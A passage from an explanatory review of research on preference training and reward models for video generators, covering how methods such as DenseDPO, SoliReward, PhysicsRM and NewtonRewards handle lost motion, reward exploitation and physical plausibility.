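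Training on such preferences makes generators produce less movement. Yang and colleagues measured this with VBench's "dynamic degree", which rises with the amount of movement in a generator's clips. The score of VideoCrafter2, an open generator, fell from 42.5 to 32.6 after training with VideoDPO, an earlier method that builds preference pairs from automatic scores. Its total VBench score rose from 80.4 to 81.9, so a developer who looked only at the total would have seen an improvement.

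McSc corrects for this by changing the weight of the two clips in the DPO loss:

w_preferred = 0.5 + σ(d)

w_rejected = 2 − w_preferred

Here d is the reward model's estimate of how much more object and camera movement the preferred clip has than the rejected one. If both clips move equally, each weight is 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. If d is −2, meaning the preferred clip moves less, its weight drops to 0.62 and the generator learns less from it.

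With this correction, dynamic degree reached 43.3, slightly above the original generator. It is unclear how much the weights contributed. When the preferred clip is the slower one, the formula also raises the weight of the livelier, rejected clip to 1.38, which pushes the generator away from it more strongly. Yang and colleagues also chose their training pairs with a different reward model from VideoDPO's, and their comparison of dynamic degree does not include the new pairs without the correction.

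### Giving both clips the same motion

Wu and colleagues changed the pairs instead of the loss. Normally, the two clips in a pair start from unrelated noise, so they can differ in everything, including how much they move. DenseDPO starts both from the same real video, x, and mixes in noise, ε:

x_η = (1 − η) · x + η · ε

The team makes two copies of the real video with different noise but the same η, between 0.65 and 0.8, and the generator then removes the noise from each. When η is 0.75, a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 in the real video still contributes 0.2 to the pixel's value in each copy. Generators determine the large movements in the first denoising steps, which these copies skip. Both finished clips therefore follow the movement in the real video and differ mainly in details such as hands and textures. Since neither clip is slower, annotators can no longer favour one for its slower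 movement.

The copies must be made with the same amount of noise, η. When Wu and colleagues used different amounts, people usually preferred the clip made with less noise. The training loss fell quickly, but the generator's videos did not improve. The team suspects that the generator had learned to recognise statistical traces of the noise level instead of what people liked.

Because the two clips line up in time, annotators can also compare them second by second. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip was better than the other in some seconds. A single label for such a pair would either record a tie or reward one whole clip, including its flawed seconds.

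The team trained separate copies of one generator on each kind of data. For ordinary DPO, annotators labelled 30,000 pairs, and about 10,000 remained after the team removed ties. For DenseDPO, they labelled 10,000 pairs second by second, which took about as long as labelling the 30,000. The table shows the results on 419 prompts that ask for lively action. Dynamic degree comes from VBench and the other scores from VisionReward.

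| Training | Dynamic degree | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Match with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 83.7 | 0.112 | 0.154 | 0.261 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.6 | 0.172 | 0.239 | 0.355 |
| Same-motion pairs, one label each | 80.0 | 0.152 | 0.229 | 0.347 |
| Same-motion pairs, one label per second (DenseDPO) | 84.7 | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.359 |

Ordinary DPO improved everything except movement. Training on same-motion pairs with one label each kept most of the movement but improved quality less, which the team attributes to the lack of variety within each pair. Labelling each second separately brought quality up to the level of ordinary DPO. On a second set of prompts, people also saw much more movement in DenseDPO's clips than in ordinary DPO's and rated the two about equal otherwise.

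This removes the incentive to keep a scene still, but it teaches the generator little about gravity. If the real video shows a falling ball, both clips should show nearly the same fall, so the label cannot indicate how fast a ball should drop. The label can still penalise a hand that merges with a cup.

*PhyGDPO* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem with the labels. When a generator cannot yet produce a difficult event correctly, even the preferred clip in a pair may break physical laws. PhyGDPO therefore uses real footage as the preferred clip, as Reg-DPO does, with the same risk that the generator copies the footage's texture instead of its physics.

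### When the reward model misreads a clip

Better labels do not help if the reward model cannot detect what they describe. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 videos that AI models had edited, for example by changing a person's clothes. They made three copies of each edited video without changing its length. The first kept every second frame and showed it twice, the second kept every fourth frame and showed it four times, and the third repeated the opening frame throughout.

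In 98% of cases, VideoReward gave its highest motion score to one of the altered copies. Random choice would do so 75% of the time, since three of the four versions are altered. The average motion score rose from −0.65 for the original to −0.13 for the frozen copy, even though VideoReward's instructions specify a low motion score for largely static clips. VideoReward's low frame rate cannot explain this, because a frozen clip looks frozen at any frame rate.

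VideoReward's overall score did better than its motion score, but it still chose an altered copy 76% of the time, about the same as chance. Its text-matching score usually favoured the original, which partly offset the motion score.

In a separate test, 25 human raters preferred the original to the mildest alteration in 96% of votes. Across all pairs with altered motion, VideoReward's motion score agreed with the majority of raters only 23% of the time.

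The error may still have come from the training labels. If the steadier clip in VideoReward's training pairs usually had fewer faults, the model could have learned to treat steadiness itself as quality. It would then score a frozen clip too highly even if every label was reasonable. The test videos also came from editing models, whose output was not in VideoReward's training data, so the 98% may overstate how often it makes this mistake on ordinary generated clips.

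Li and colleagues then examined their own reward model, which uses a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal activity could tell frozen clips from originals 96% of the time, but only 53% of the time for the milder alterations. After further training, the reward model still recognised the mildest alteration only 47% of the time. More labels of the same kind would probably have helped little, because the network hardly detected the difference.

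The team therefore gave the network a second input, the change in each pixel from one frame to the next:

Δ_t = tanh(x_(t+1) − x_t)

This input is zero wherever nothing changes, so repeated frames stand out. After training with it on altered copies, the reward model ranked the original first in all 120 cases.

The reward model also needed training examples of false motion, which the team made by shifting and rotating each frame at random. This produces a lot of change but no sensible movement. Without these examples, the reward model preferred the original video to the shaken copy only 53% of the time. A generator rewarded for movement alone can score well by shaking the frame, just as one rewarded for following a rule about an object's motion can score well by making the object vanish.

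Reward models are also unreliable at detecting physically implausible movement. *PhyMotion* (2026) describes a generated clip of a flying kick that VideoReward scored well above average, even though the person ends up hanging in the air. In the same study, six people compared 1,200 pairs of clips for body structure, balance and natural movement. Existing automatic scores, including VideoReward's, typically agreed with them only 50–66% of the time. Since people could judge these qualities, the remedy here is to give the reward model better information about the body, not to change the annotators.

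### When training pushes too far

A faulty reward can do little harm until a generator is trained heavily on it. Li and colleagues tested a reward that combined how well a video matched the instruction, how similar it was to the source video and how consistent its frames were. When they used the reward to pick the best of several finished videos, the amount of motion did not noticeably change. When they fine-tuned UniVideo, a video-editing model, on the same reward, motion fell by 61%, while the match with the text improved slightly. Ordinary outputs probably include few nearly frozen videos to select, whereas fine-tuning can make them common.

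The effect varied between models. With CogVideoX-2b and only eight source videos, the same reward increased motion by 19%, while training on VideoScore reduced it by 42%. The reward model with the extra motion input kept motion close to its original level in both cases (+1% and +9%). Strong optimisation therefore did not reduce motion when the reward model could detect a drop in motion.

Developers can limit such damage with a larger β, a shorter training run or, as with Flow-DPO, a constant β at every noise level. They can also combine several rewards. Li and colleagues note that the developers of LongCat-Video, a generator from the Chinese company Meituan, did this after training on a reward had produced static clips.

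*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a project with Tencent, instead makes the reward model harder to exploit. Its annotators watch one clip at a time and mark it pass or fail on physical plausibility, subject deformity and match with the prompt. The guide for plausibility covers acceleration, gravity, collisions, and how materials such as water and cloth behave. Five annotators who tried both methods agreed more on these verdicts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49) than on comparisons of two clips (0.35).

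The team labelled 250,000 clips and formed 350,000 preference pairs by matching clips that passed with clips that failed, even if their prompts differed. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss only trains the reward model to score passing clips above failing ones. It doesn't limit how much the scores of passing clips can differ, so the model may score a few far higher because of an irrelevant feature, such as strong colours. GRPO then trains the generator to produce more of that feature.

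To prevent this, Lian and colleagues added 150,000 pairs in which both clips had passed. If d is the difference between their scores, the penalty is

−½ · log σ(d) − ½ · log σ(−d)

Two good clips count as a tie, and the loss for a tie is 0.69 when their scores are equal, 0.81 when they differ by one point and 1.55 when they differ by three, so training pulls the scores of good clips together. The team did not treat two failed clips as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other. VideoReward's ties, by contrast, come from direct comparisons and can include two bad clips.

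They then trained HunyuanVideo on different rewards with DanceGRPO. The SoliReward score in the table combines plausibility and deformity. Human fidelity comes from VBench-2.0.

| Reward used for training | VideoReward's motion score | SoliReward score | Human fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | −0.10 | 4.56 | 84.3% |
| VideoReward's motion score | 0.16 | 4.90 | 87.0% |
| SoliReward without pairs of passes | 0.17 | not reported | 86.9% |
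| SoliReward | 0.33 | 5.36 | 90.0% |

SoliReward did best on all three measures, but the measures are not equally strong evidence. One is SoliReward's own score, which was also the training target. The other two come from outside teams. One of these, human fidelity, covers anatomy, clothing and whether a person's identity stays the same, so it is a reasonable test for deformed bodies but not for falls or collisions. The claim that SoliReward made events more plausible therefore depends mainly on its own score and on examples the team selected.

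The version without pairs of passes was trained on labels about physics and deformity, yet it did no better than VideoReward's motion score on human fidelity. It was almost as accurate as the full SoliReward model at telling passes from failures (77.6% against 78.3%). SoliReward's advantage on human fidelity therefore seems to come mostly from the penalty, which makes the reward harder to exploit, rather than from asking annotators about physics.

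Training on SoliReward even raised VideoReward's motion score more than training on that score directly did. The generator trained on VideoReward could evidently have scored higher on its own target, so the comparison partly reflects how easy each reward is to train on, as well as what each one measures.

### Where general preferences improved physics

The same experiments also show gains from general preferences. Training on VideoReward's motion score raised the SoliReward score by 0.33 points, about 42% of the gain from training on SoliReward itself, and raised human fidelity by 2.7 percentage points. Most of the fidelity gain came from people keeping the same identity throughout a clip, which rose from 74.6% to 83.6%. Anatomy improved slightly, from 89.2% to 90.1%, and clothing got worse, from 89.1% to 87.1%. These measurements suggest a partial improvement, although Lian and colleagues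 conclude from example videos that VideoReward's motion score fails to correct physical violations and deformities.

VideoReward also detected some of these faults when used as a judge. It was given pairs of clips in which one had passed on plausibility and deformity and the other had failed. It scored the passing clip higher in 71.6% of pairs from generators such as Veo 3 and Wan 2.2, but in only 54.4% of pairs from the team's own collection. SoliReward reached 80.1% and 78.5% on the same two sets.

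Wu and colleagues' results for ordinary DPO suggest the same conclusion. Their annotators judged text match, visual quality and temporal consistency, but not physics as such. After training, the model's temporal consistency, as measured by VisionReward, rose from 0.354 to 0.636 on prompts with difficult movement. This score combines stability, physics and whether objects keep their form. Less movement could explain part of the increase, but DenseDPO gained almost as much without reducing movement, reaching 0.632.

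Preference training can also increase motion when the reward directly assesses it. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) trained a reward model to assess action consistency and motion effectiveness. Training CogVideoX on this reward raised its motion smoothness from 86.5 to 90.3 and its dynamic degree from 31.3 to 32.0, but made the subject's appearance slightly less consistent. A video with smooth motion can still show objects moving in ways that violate gravity.

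These gains make sense for errors that people notice. An extra arm or a melting face is both ugly and impossible, so people usually count it against an output when they give a general preference. They often miss subtler errors, so general preference training can reduce the obvious errors while leaving the subtler ones in place or making them more common. A combined score such as human fidelity or temporal consistency would rise in either case.

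## What if those giving feedback are asked about physics itself?

A general preference label mixes physics with other qualities, so several teams have asked about physics separately and built rewards from the answers. SoliReward's annotators marked clips for plausibility, but its advantage seems to have come mostly from the penalty on its scores, so asking about physics separately may not be enough. These rewards also still depend on a person or a VLM noticing physical errors.

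### Scoring plausibility alone

In *PhysCorr*, Wang, Wang and Li (2025) collected human scores for 3,000 generated videos, ten for each of 300 prompts. The scores ran from 0 to 1 and covered only physical plausibility. The team chose 50 of the prompts because their physics is difficult for generators, and the other 250 at random. The paper doesn't report how many people scored each video or what instructions they had.

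The team used these scores to train a reward model, PhysicsRM, which combines two measurements:

score = w · stability + (1 − w) · mechanics

Training sets the weight w. Stability concerns changes within objects. An existing image network, DINOv2, turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the stability score is the average similarity between the lists for consecutive frames. The score would fall if a dog's fur changed pattern. But a video that repeats a single frame gets the highest possible score, so this half of the reward favours still videos, much as VideoReward's motion score does.

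The mechanics score concerns interactions between objects. A language model reads the prompt and writes an easy question and a harder one. For a knife cutting meat, the easy question might be whether the blade touches the meat, and the harder one whether it leaves a cut. A small VLM answers from the video. The score is 0 if the video fails the easy question, 0.5 if it passes only that one, and 1 if it passes both.

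To train a generator, Wang and colleagues had it make four videos for each of 108 prompts. The videos with the highest and lowest PhysicsRM scores formed a DPO pair. The loss multiplied each pair by a weight:

weight = 0.58 / (density of the higher score × density of the lower score)

The density measures how common a score is among all the generated videos. The team describe the weight as favouring pairs with a large difference in score, but the formula depends only on how rare the two scores are. Extreme scores are usually rare, so pairs with a large difference often do get a large weight. However, if each score in one pair is ten times rarer than in another, the first pair counts 100 times as much, so a few of the 108 pairs could dominate training.

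The gains were small. On VBench-2.0, the mechanics score rose from 65.6 to 67.1 for VideoCrafter2 and from 60.9 to 62.6 for Wan 2.1. The largest change was in VideoCrafter2's score for rational motion, which rose from 17.2 to 22.4, an increase the paper gives as 30%. Wan 2.1's score for changes in materials fell slightly. The benchmark is independent of PhysicsRM, but the team report no repeated runs or human comparison, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The preference for stillness did little visible harm, as dynamic degree fell only from 42.5 to 41.7 for VideoCrafter2 and rose from 94.4 to 94.8 for Wan 2.1.

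### Using human choices to train an encoder

*PhysMaster* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a network called PhysEncoder to a generator that animates a starting image. The image contains clues about what should happen next, including what objects are made of and whether anything supports them. PhysEncoder turns the image into extra input for the generator. Nobody can write down the correct numbers for this input, so the team trained PhysEncoder through the videos it helped to produce.

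Training had three stages. First, the generator and PhysEncoder learned together from example videos. Flow-DPO then adjusted a small set of added weights in the generator, using pairs of videos the generator had made from the same image and prompt. The last stage used the same loss, with the generator frozen, to change only the final part of PhysEncoder. For general scenes, annotators chose the more plausible video in each pair, and the team needed only 500 human-labelled examples.

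The next table shows scores on 344 prompts from the first VideoPhy benchmark.

| Training | Physical common sense | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Supervised, without PhysEncoder | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Supervised, with PhysEncoder | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| The same, then DPO for the generator and for PhysEncoder | 0.40 | 0.67 |

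PhysEncoder didn't improve the clips' physics until it was trained with DPO. If the scores are shares of the 344 clips, chance could explain the difference between 0.35 and 0.40, but probably not the whole rise from 0.29 to 0.40. The paper doesn't say whether people or VideoPhy's automatic rater gave these scores.

In a separate user study, people compared how well the original generator, the version after the first stage and the final version followed physical laws. They preferred the final version 66.9% of the time for solid objects and 71.1% for fluids. This is good evidence that the full training helped, but the study didn't include a version trained using DPO without PhysEncoder, so it can't show how much the encoder contributed.

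Ji and colleagues also tested the method on falling objects. A simulator supplied the correct fall, so a program could label the pairs by comparing each video with the simulation. The average error in an object's position fell from 0.107 to 0.053 after supervised training and to 0.047 after both DPO stages. Supervised training on correct examples accounted for about 90% of the improvement. When they applied DPO only to PhysEncoder, and not to the generator, the error stayed at 0.053. They suggest that PhysEncoder can't learn much from a generator that hasn't been adjusted towards plausible motion.

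### Real videos as the preferred examples

*Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses real footage as the preferred example, as Reg-DPO and PhyGDPO do. In its method, PhysHPO, a VLM first removes anything that isn't real footage from a large video collection. The team then score the remaining videos for how well they show 17 physical phenomena and keep a varied selection. The VLM therefore only has to judge whether the footage is real and useful, not whether an event is possible.

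PhysHPO compares each real video with flawed alternatives at four levels:

- The instance level compares whole videos. One rejected video comes from the original generator and looks as similar as possible to the real one but contains physical faults. Another comes from a prompt with parts hidden, so some of the content is missing.
- The state level replaces a few frames at the beginning or end, which trains the generator to keep those states consistent.
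- The motion level compares structural information from the real and flawed videos, such as paths or optical flow.
- The semantic level compares captions. A VLM changes the original caption just enough to describe the faults in the generated video, and the generator learns to prefer the original.

The motion level limits the risk that the generator learns the footage's texture instead of its physics, because a falling ball's path contains little information about the picture's sharpness. The risk remains at the instance level, though choosing a generated video that looks similar to the footage reduces it.

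The team report improvements on VideoPhy, PhyGenBench and VBench, and in a user study. They also report that the trained generator can still make creative scenes that break physical laws, which matters for cartoons and magic.

### GPT-4o as the judge of robot videos

For ReWorld, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o score about 20,000 robot videos, on a scale of 1 to 6, for physical realism, the robot's own movement, task completion and visual quality. The instructions for physical realism mention collisions, gravity, friction and grip. The team then looked for pairs of videos of the same task whose scores differed by more than two points on one quality and by less than half a point on the other three. Since GPT-4o gave whole numbers, the other three scores had to be equal.

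About 55,000 of the dataset's 235,000 pairs isolate physical realism in this way. This is a sensible way to stop picture quality from deciding the physics label, provided GPT-4o can judge both. But the videos come from RH20T, a collection of recordings of real robots. A real recording can show a clumsy grip or a dropped object, but it can't show a hand passing through a cup. Large differences in physical realism between these videos must come from something other than broken physical laws, such as awkward contact or GPT-4o's errors.

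The resulting reward model, HERO, has a separate output for each quality. Its physics output uses an early layer of a video network, which the team expect to retain fine detail about edges and movement. They tested HERO against five human experts on 300 videos. The physics output was the least accurate of the four, at 79.1%, compared with 87.2% for the robot's movement. These test videos also came from RH20T, so the result doesn't show how well HERO detects impossible events in generated video.

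Peng and colleagues then trained Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA, with a version of PPO. This older relative of GRPO compares each reward with the prediction of a second network instead of a group average. PPO needs to know how much more probable a video has become since the last update. The team estimate this from the generator's error on noisy copies of the video:

ratio = e^(old error − new error)

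If the error falls by 0.1, the method treats the video as 1.1 times as probable as before. Unlike Flow-GRPO, it doesn't need a probability for each denoising step.

GPT-4o rated the physical realism of the original Cosmos at 4.2 out of 10. The rating rose to 5.1 after supervised training on robot videos and to 5.9 after training on HERO. The reward added 0.8 points, slightly less than the 0.9 from supervised training. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for HERO, so this evaluation is not independent and can't reveal contact errors that GPT-4o overlooks.

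### Training through a VLM's answers

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) describes a method that uses an unmodified VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instead of training a reward model. It sends the generator's video to the VLM and uses the VLM's answers to adjust the generator directly.

A language model breaks each prompt into objects, people and interactions, then writes questions about text match, physics and visual quality. For the questions on physics and visual quality, the VLM also receives a real video with the same caption. Each reference answer is written in advance and begins with "yes" or "no", followed by an explanation. The method keeps only examples whose reference answers are all "yes".

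During training, the VLM receives the question and the videos, and the loss measures how improbable it finds each word of the reference answer:

L = −average of log P(next word | videos, question, earlier words of the reference answer)

For questions about text match, the input contains only the generated video. The method uses reward backpropagation to trace the loss back through the VLM, the video decoder and the last few denoising steps to the generator's weights. An explanation can contain hundreds of words, so it gives a more detailed signal than a single score.

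This signal is weakest where the VLM overlooks an error. If the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the total loss before averaging. If it wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for a flawed video, the word adds only 0.05, so it hardly pushes the generator to change. The real video may help the VLM notice such errors, since VLM judges do better when they can compare two clips. Small changes to the pixels may also make "yes" more probable without correcting the event, as with other uses of reward backpropagation.

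The method raised the overall VBench-2.0 score of the smallest version of Wan 2.1 by 2.39 points, to 55.38. Training on VideoReward instead gave 53.55. The overall score also covers creativity, control and human fidelity, so it is only weak evidence about physics.

*Diffusion-DRF* calls its reward "free" because it requires no preference labels, but it does require a captioned real video for every training prompt, 5,077 in total. Such videos are easy to find for common scenes but harder to find for rare crashes and unusual experiments, where a physics reward would be most useful.

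### WorldPhyReward and the test on 50 pairs

Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldPhy*, returned to human judges, but asked much narrower questions. Four annotators with experience in robotics examined about 2,000 generated robot videos. They gave yes-or-no verdicts on six kinds of physical fault:

- Objects or parts of the robot appear, vanish or change identity.
- Rigid things bend or change size.
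- Joints move in ways that their construction doesn't allow.
- Solid objects pass through one another.
- An object moves without contact that would explain it.
- An object hovers, falls at the wrong speed or changes direction without a cause.

A seventh verdict covered whether the robot followed its instructions. GPT-6 Astra wrote an explanation for each fault the annotators had marked. If it couldn't find the fault, an annotator checked again and, if the fault was real, described it and gave an approximate time. People then checked the explanations. In this procedure, people decide whether a fault exists, and the VLM is used mainly for the writing, which is more laborious.

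The team used over 12,000 of these verdicts, with explanations, to train and test WorldPhyReward, a version of Qwen3.5-9B. The model writes a reason for each of the seven points and then gives its verdict. The training loss weights text about faults twice as heavily, because the model otherwise tended to overlook subtle ones. This raised its accuracy on 1,400 test verdicts from 66.8% to 73.7%. A model that always answered that there was no fault would score 56%.

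Without special training, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 71.1% and GPT-6 Astra 66.8%. WorldPhyReward's advantage came from judging faults such as changing shapes and objects passing through one another. It scored lowest on the questions closest to the laws of motion. On whether contact explained an object's motion, it was level with Gemini at about 70%, and on support, falling and collisions, it scored 65.8% to Gemini's 69.0%.

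Chu and colleagues also tested whether reward models predicted people's overall choices between two robot videos. In 50 pairs from generators that had supplied none of WorldPhyReward's training videos, WorldPhyReward matched the human choice 38 times. RoboJudge-9B, another judge for robot video, matched it 28 times, and VideoCon-Physics, the automatic rater from the first VideoPhy, matched it 26 times.

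The sample is small, so the margins of error are wide. The 26 matches are compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 39% to 65%, and the 38 matches with 63% to 86%. The test therefore suggests that WorldPhyReward is better than VideoCon-Physics, but not by how much, and it doesn't show whether VideoCon-Physics or RoboJudge-9B is better. A second set of 50 pairs, from generators that had supplied training videos, gave a similar result, with 39 matches for WorldPhyReward and 20 for VideoCon-Physics.

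People could also answer that they had no preference, so guessing would not necessarily give 50%. This option probably helped WorldPhyReward, because its total is a whole number from 0 to 7 and two videos can easily tie. VideoCon-Physics gives finely graded probabilities that rarely match exactly, so it would get almost every human tie wrong, however well it judged physics. The annotators were also stating an overall preference, so the test doesn't isolate physics.

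A more direct result is that, across the 200 videos behind the test verdicts, WorldPhyReward's total for the six physical points had a correlation of 0.62 with people's total. The correlation was 0.43 for RoboJudge-9B and less than 0.1 for VideoCon-Physics, VideoReward and VideoPhy-2's automatic rater. The team have not yet trained a generator on WorldPhyReward, so nobody knows how well its scores would match people's once a generator learned to raise them.

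### Label costs, missed errors and independent tests

The table shows where each method's judgements came from and how its makers tested the result.

| Method | Judge | Material judged | Test of the trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysCorr | People, then PhysicsRM | 3,000 scored videos | VBench and VBench-2.0 |
| PhysMaster (general scenes) | People | 500 labelled examples | VideoPhy and a user study |
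| PhysHPO | A VLM that selects real videos | A subset of an existing collection | VideoPhy, PhyGenBench, VBench and a user study |
| ReWorld | GPT-4o | About 20,000 scored videos | Ratings by GPT-4o and measures of picture quality |
| Diffusion-DRF | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5,077 real videos with captions | VBench-2.0 |
| WorldPhyReward | Four people | About 2,000 videos | None yet |

Among the methods that relied on human judges, PhysMaster needed the fewest labels, but its pairs came from one generator and reflect that generator's mistakes. A developer with a different generator might have to collect new pairs. A reward model costs more at the start but can then score videos from several generators, as PhysicsRM did for VideoCrafter2 and Wan 2.1. Replacing people with a VLM saves most of the labelling cost, but the VLM doesn't notice more than people do.

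An evaluation that is independent of training can also be unreliable. VideoPhy and its automatic rater played no part in training PhysMaster, so they can't share a reward model's mistakes. But the rater's scores had almost no correlation with people's judgments on robot videos. If it produced PhysMaster's scores, that is a reason to doubt them, even though PhysMaster's scenes were more general. The user study is more convincing because people compared the videos specifically for physics. For ReWorld, a similar comparison by people who had no part in the labelling would be more informative than another round of GPT-4o ratings.

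The judges' input also limits what they can detect. HERO receives only eight small frames from each generated video, half the frames Cosmos produces, so it can miss a brief failure of contact. WorldPhyReward receives about five frames per second. A cup that falls from a table in 0.4 seconds appears in the air in only two or three frames, which is barely enough to tell whether it speeds up. NewtonRewards doesn't need a judge to notice this because it calculates the reward from the motion.

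## Can a reward check physics without human judgement?

A program that measures a falling cup's speed in every frame needs something to compare the measurement with. Researchers have built rewards that use the correct motion from a simulator, an equation that correct motion must satisfy, or an estimate of what should come next from a network trained to predict real video.

### Comparing a generated fall with a simulated one

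In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) studied a single task, in which a generator receives an image of an object hanging in mid-air and has to show it falling. For testing, they filmed 361 real drops, using a wire too thin to see to hold each object still until release. For training, they used Kubric, a program that simulates and renders moving objects and records exactly where everything is.

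They first gave Open-Sora 1.2, an open video generator, ordinary supervised training on 5,000 simulated drops. The generator then made its own version of each drop, and a reward scored how closely this matched the simulated clip. The team tried three rewards:

- The outline reward is the overlap (IoU) between the object's outlines in the two clips.
- The flow reward is the difference between the two clips' optical flow, with a minus sign so that a smaller difference scores higher.
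- The depth reward does the same with each pixel's estimated distance from the camera.

Existing networks estimate these quantities from the generated clip, so no human has to judge it. Training then backpropagates the reward through all the denoising steps.

In the table, position error is the average distance between the object's centre in the generated clip and its centre in the reference clip. The simulated tests use objects and backgrounds that were not in the training data.

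| Training | Position error, real drops | Overlap, real drops | Position error, simulated drops | Overlap, simulated drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Open-Sora) | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| Supervised | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| The same, then outline reward | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| The same, then flow reward | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| The same, then depth reward | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

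On real drops, the best of the other seven generators, CogVideoX-5B, had a position error of 0.138, and Sora's was 0.174. Many of their objects never moved. Supervised training accounts for about 92% of Open-Sora's total improvement in position error on real drops, so the rewards added much less. Each reward also mainly improved what it measured. The flow reward brought the object's path closer to the correct one but nearly halved the overlap on simulated drops, which suggests the object's shape became less accurate.

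The trained model did worse outside its training range. In training, objects fell from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, one to three metres from the camera. In a test with heights up to 2.5 metres and distances up to five metres, the average error in the landing time rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds, when even a fall from 2.5 metres takes only 0.71 seconds.

Comparing a generated clip with a simulated one also has a problem that better training can't remove, because one image can be the start of several physically correct falls. Suppose the camera is half a metre above the floor. A box one metre away and 0.75 metres up looks the same as a box three times as large, three metres away and 1.25 metres up. The nearer box lands after 0.39 seconds and the farther one after 0.50. If the simulator used the nearer box, the reward penalises the generator for correctly showing the farther one.

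Li and colleagues tested whether a generator can learn this range of outcomes. They trained it on simulated drops with more varied distances, then had it make 128 clips from each of 50 images. Individual falls were consistent with a real drop at some height and distance, but the distribution of landing times was wrong for all 50 images. At this sample size, the statistical test detects only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more between the generated and correct cumulative distributions, so the mismatches were not trivial. They matter for a robot that must prepare for every likely outcome, but much less for someone who wants one good clip.

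### Checking a rule

NewtonRewards, the method that Le and colleagues developed, tests whether an object's acceleration stays constant. Under a constant force, the velocity v changes by the same amount, a, from each frame to the next:

v(t) = v(t−1) + a

v(t+1) = v(t) + a

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes a, and rearranging gives

v(t+1) − 2v(t) + v(t−1) = 0

The left-hand side is the residual. If a ball moves at 4, 6 and 8 pixels per frame, the residual is 8 − 12 + 4 = 0. If it moves at 4, 6 and 5, the residual is 5 − 12 + 4 = −3. The reward penalises the square of the residual, which is 9 in the second example.

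The program doesn't need the object's mass, its height or the strength of gravity. The same rule covers the five kinds of motion the team studied: free fall, a horizontal throw, a throw at an upward angle, and sliding down or up a ramp with friction. Velocity comes from RAFT, a network that estimates optical flow.

Because the rule leaves so much out, it also accepts many impossible clips. A ball that floats across the room at 4 pixels per frame has a residual of 4 − 8 + 4 = 0. A ball also passes if it falls at half the real acceleration or accelerates steadily towards the ceiling. If the object vanishes, nothing moves, so the residual is again zero.

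The rule can penalise correct clips. A ball that hits the floor and stops might have speeds of 6, 8 and 0, which gives a residual of −10. Many correct clips of free fall probably include a landing, because a drop from 1.5 metres lasts 0.55 seconds and the training clips last two seconds. The formula also compares the flow at the same pixel in successive frames, but the object moves. If a small ball crosses a pixel in a single frame, the flow there might be 0, 6 and 0, which gives a residual of −12 even if the fall is correct. An empty scene can therefore score better than a correct fall, which helps explain why objects vanished when Le and colleagues trained on this rule alone.

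To stop this, they added a second penalty:

R = average over frames of ‖z_gen − z_sim‖²

Here z_gen and z_sim are encodings of a frame from the generated clip and the matching frame from a simulated clip. The encoder comes from V-JEPA 2, the latent world model described earlier. If the object vanishes, the generated frame's encoding moves away from the simulated frame's encoding and the penalty grows. The team call this term mass conservation, but it compares appearance, and two balls that look alike can have very different masses. Because of this term, the full method needs a simulated clip for every training example, as PISA does.

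### Which version worked best?

Le and colleagues gave Open-Sora 1.2 supervised training on 50,000 simulated clips, then trained copies of it on different rewards, including PISA's. The table shows how much each reward improved the supervised model. A negative number means the result got worse.

| Reward | Position error | Overlap of outlines | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
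| PISA's flow reward | 5.1% | 6.9% | −0.3% | 18.1% |
| Constant-acceleration rule alone | 3.9% | 5.6% | 2.0% | 23.8% |
| Appearance term alone | −1.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | −0.2% |
| Rule and appearance term (full method) | 12.4% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

The rule alone reduced acceleration error the most, but objects vanished in that version. A low acceleration error is therefore weak evidence that a clip is correct.

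The team rank the methods by the average of these four measures and a fifth, which also concerns shape. The full method comes first with 9.75%, ahead of 8.1% for the rule alone. The paper gives 7.6% for PISA's flow reward, although the five figures for that reward average 7.2%. Three of the five measures concern position and shape, and the ranking changes without them. For velocity and acceleration alone, the rule averages 12.9%, PISA's flow reward 8.9% and the full method 7.2%. The best argument for the full method is that it improved every measure and kept the objects in the picture.

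Reward training also helped with higher throws, steeper ramps and altered friction, which the training data did not cover. Acceleration error on these clips fell by 16%, from 6.15 to 5.16, but this is still much worse than the 3.32 that the supervised model achieved on familiar kinds of clip before any reward training.

All of these tests used simulated scenes, a fixed camera and the five kinds of motion. Real footage would be harder to check. When a camera moves, every pixel has some flow, so a camera that starts or stops suddenly would break the rule even if everything in the scene obeyed physics. The program would first have to separate the object's movement from the camera's.

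### Rebuilding the body in three dimensions

A program can check more when it has a good model of the object. *PhyMotion*, published in May 2026, does this for people, whose proportions, weight and joints vary only within limits. Its method estimates a three-dimensional body for each frame and transfers the movement to a human figure in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. MuJoCo then works out the forces that a real body would need to move in that way. The reward is the average of three scores:

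- The kinematic score falls if joints turn too fast or bend too far, or if parts of the body pass through each other.
- The contact score falls if a foot slides or sinks into the ground, if the body floats without following the path of a jump, or if its centre of mass is not above the feet.
- The dynamic score falls if the movement needs implausibly large forces at the joints or the ground, or an unusual amount of effort.

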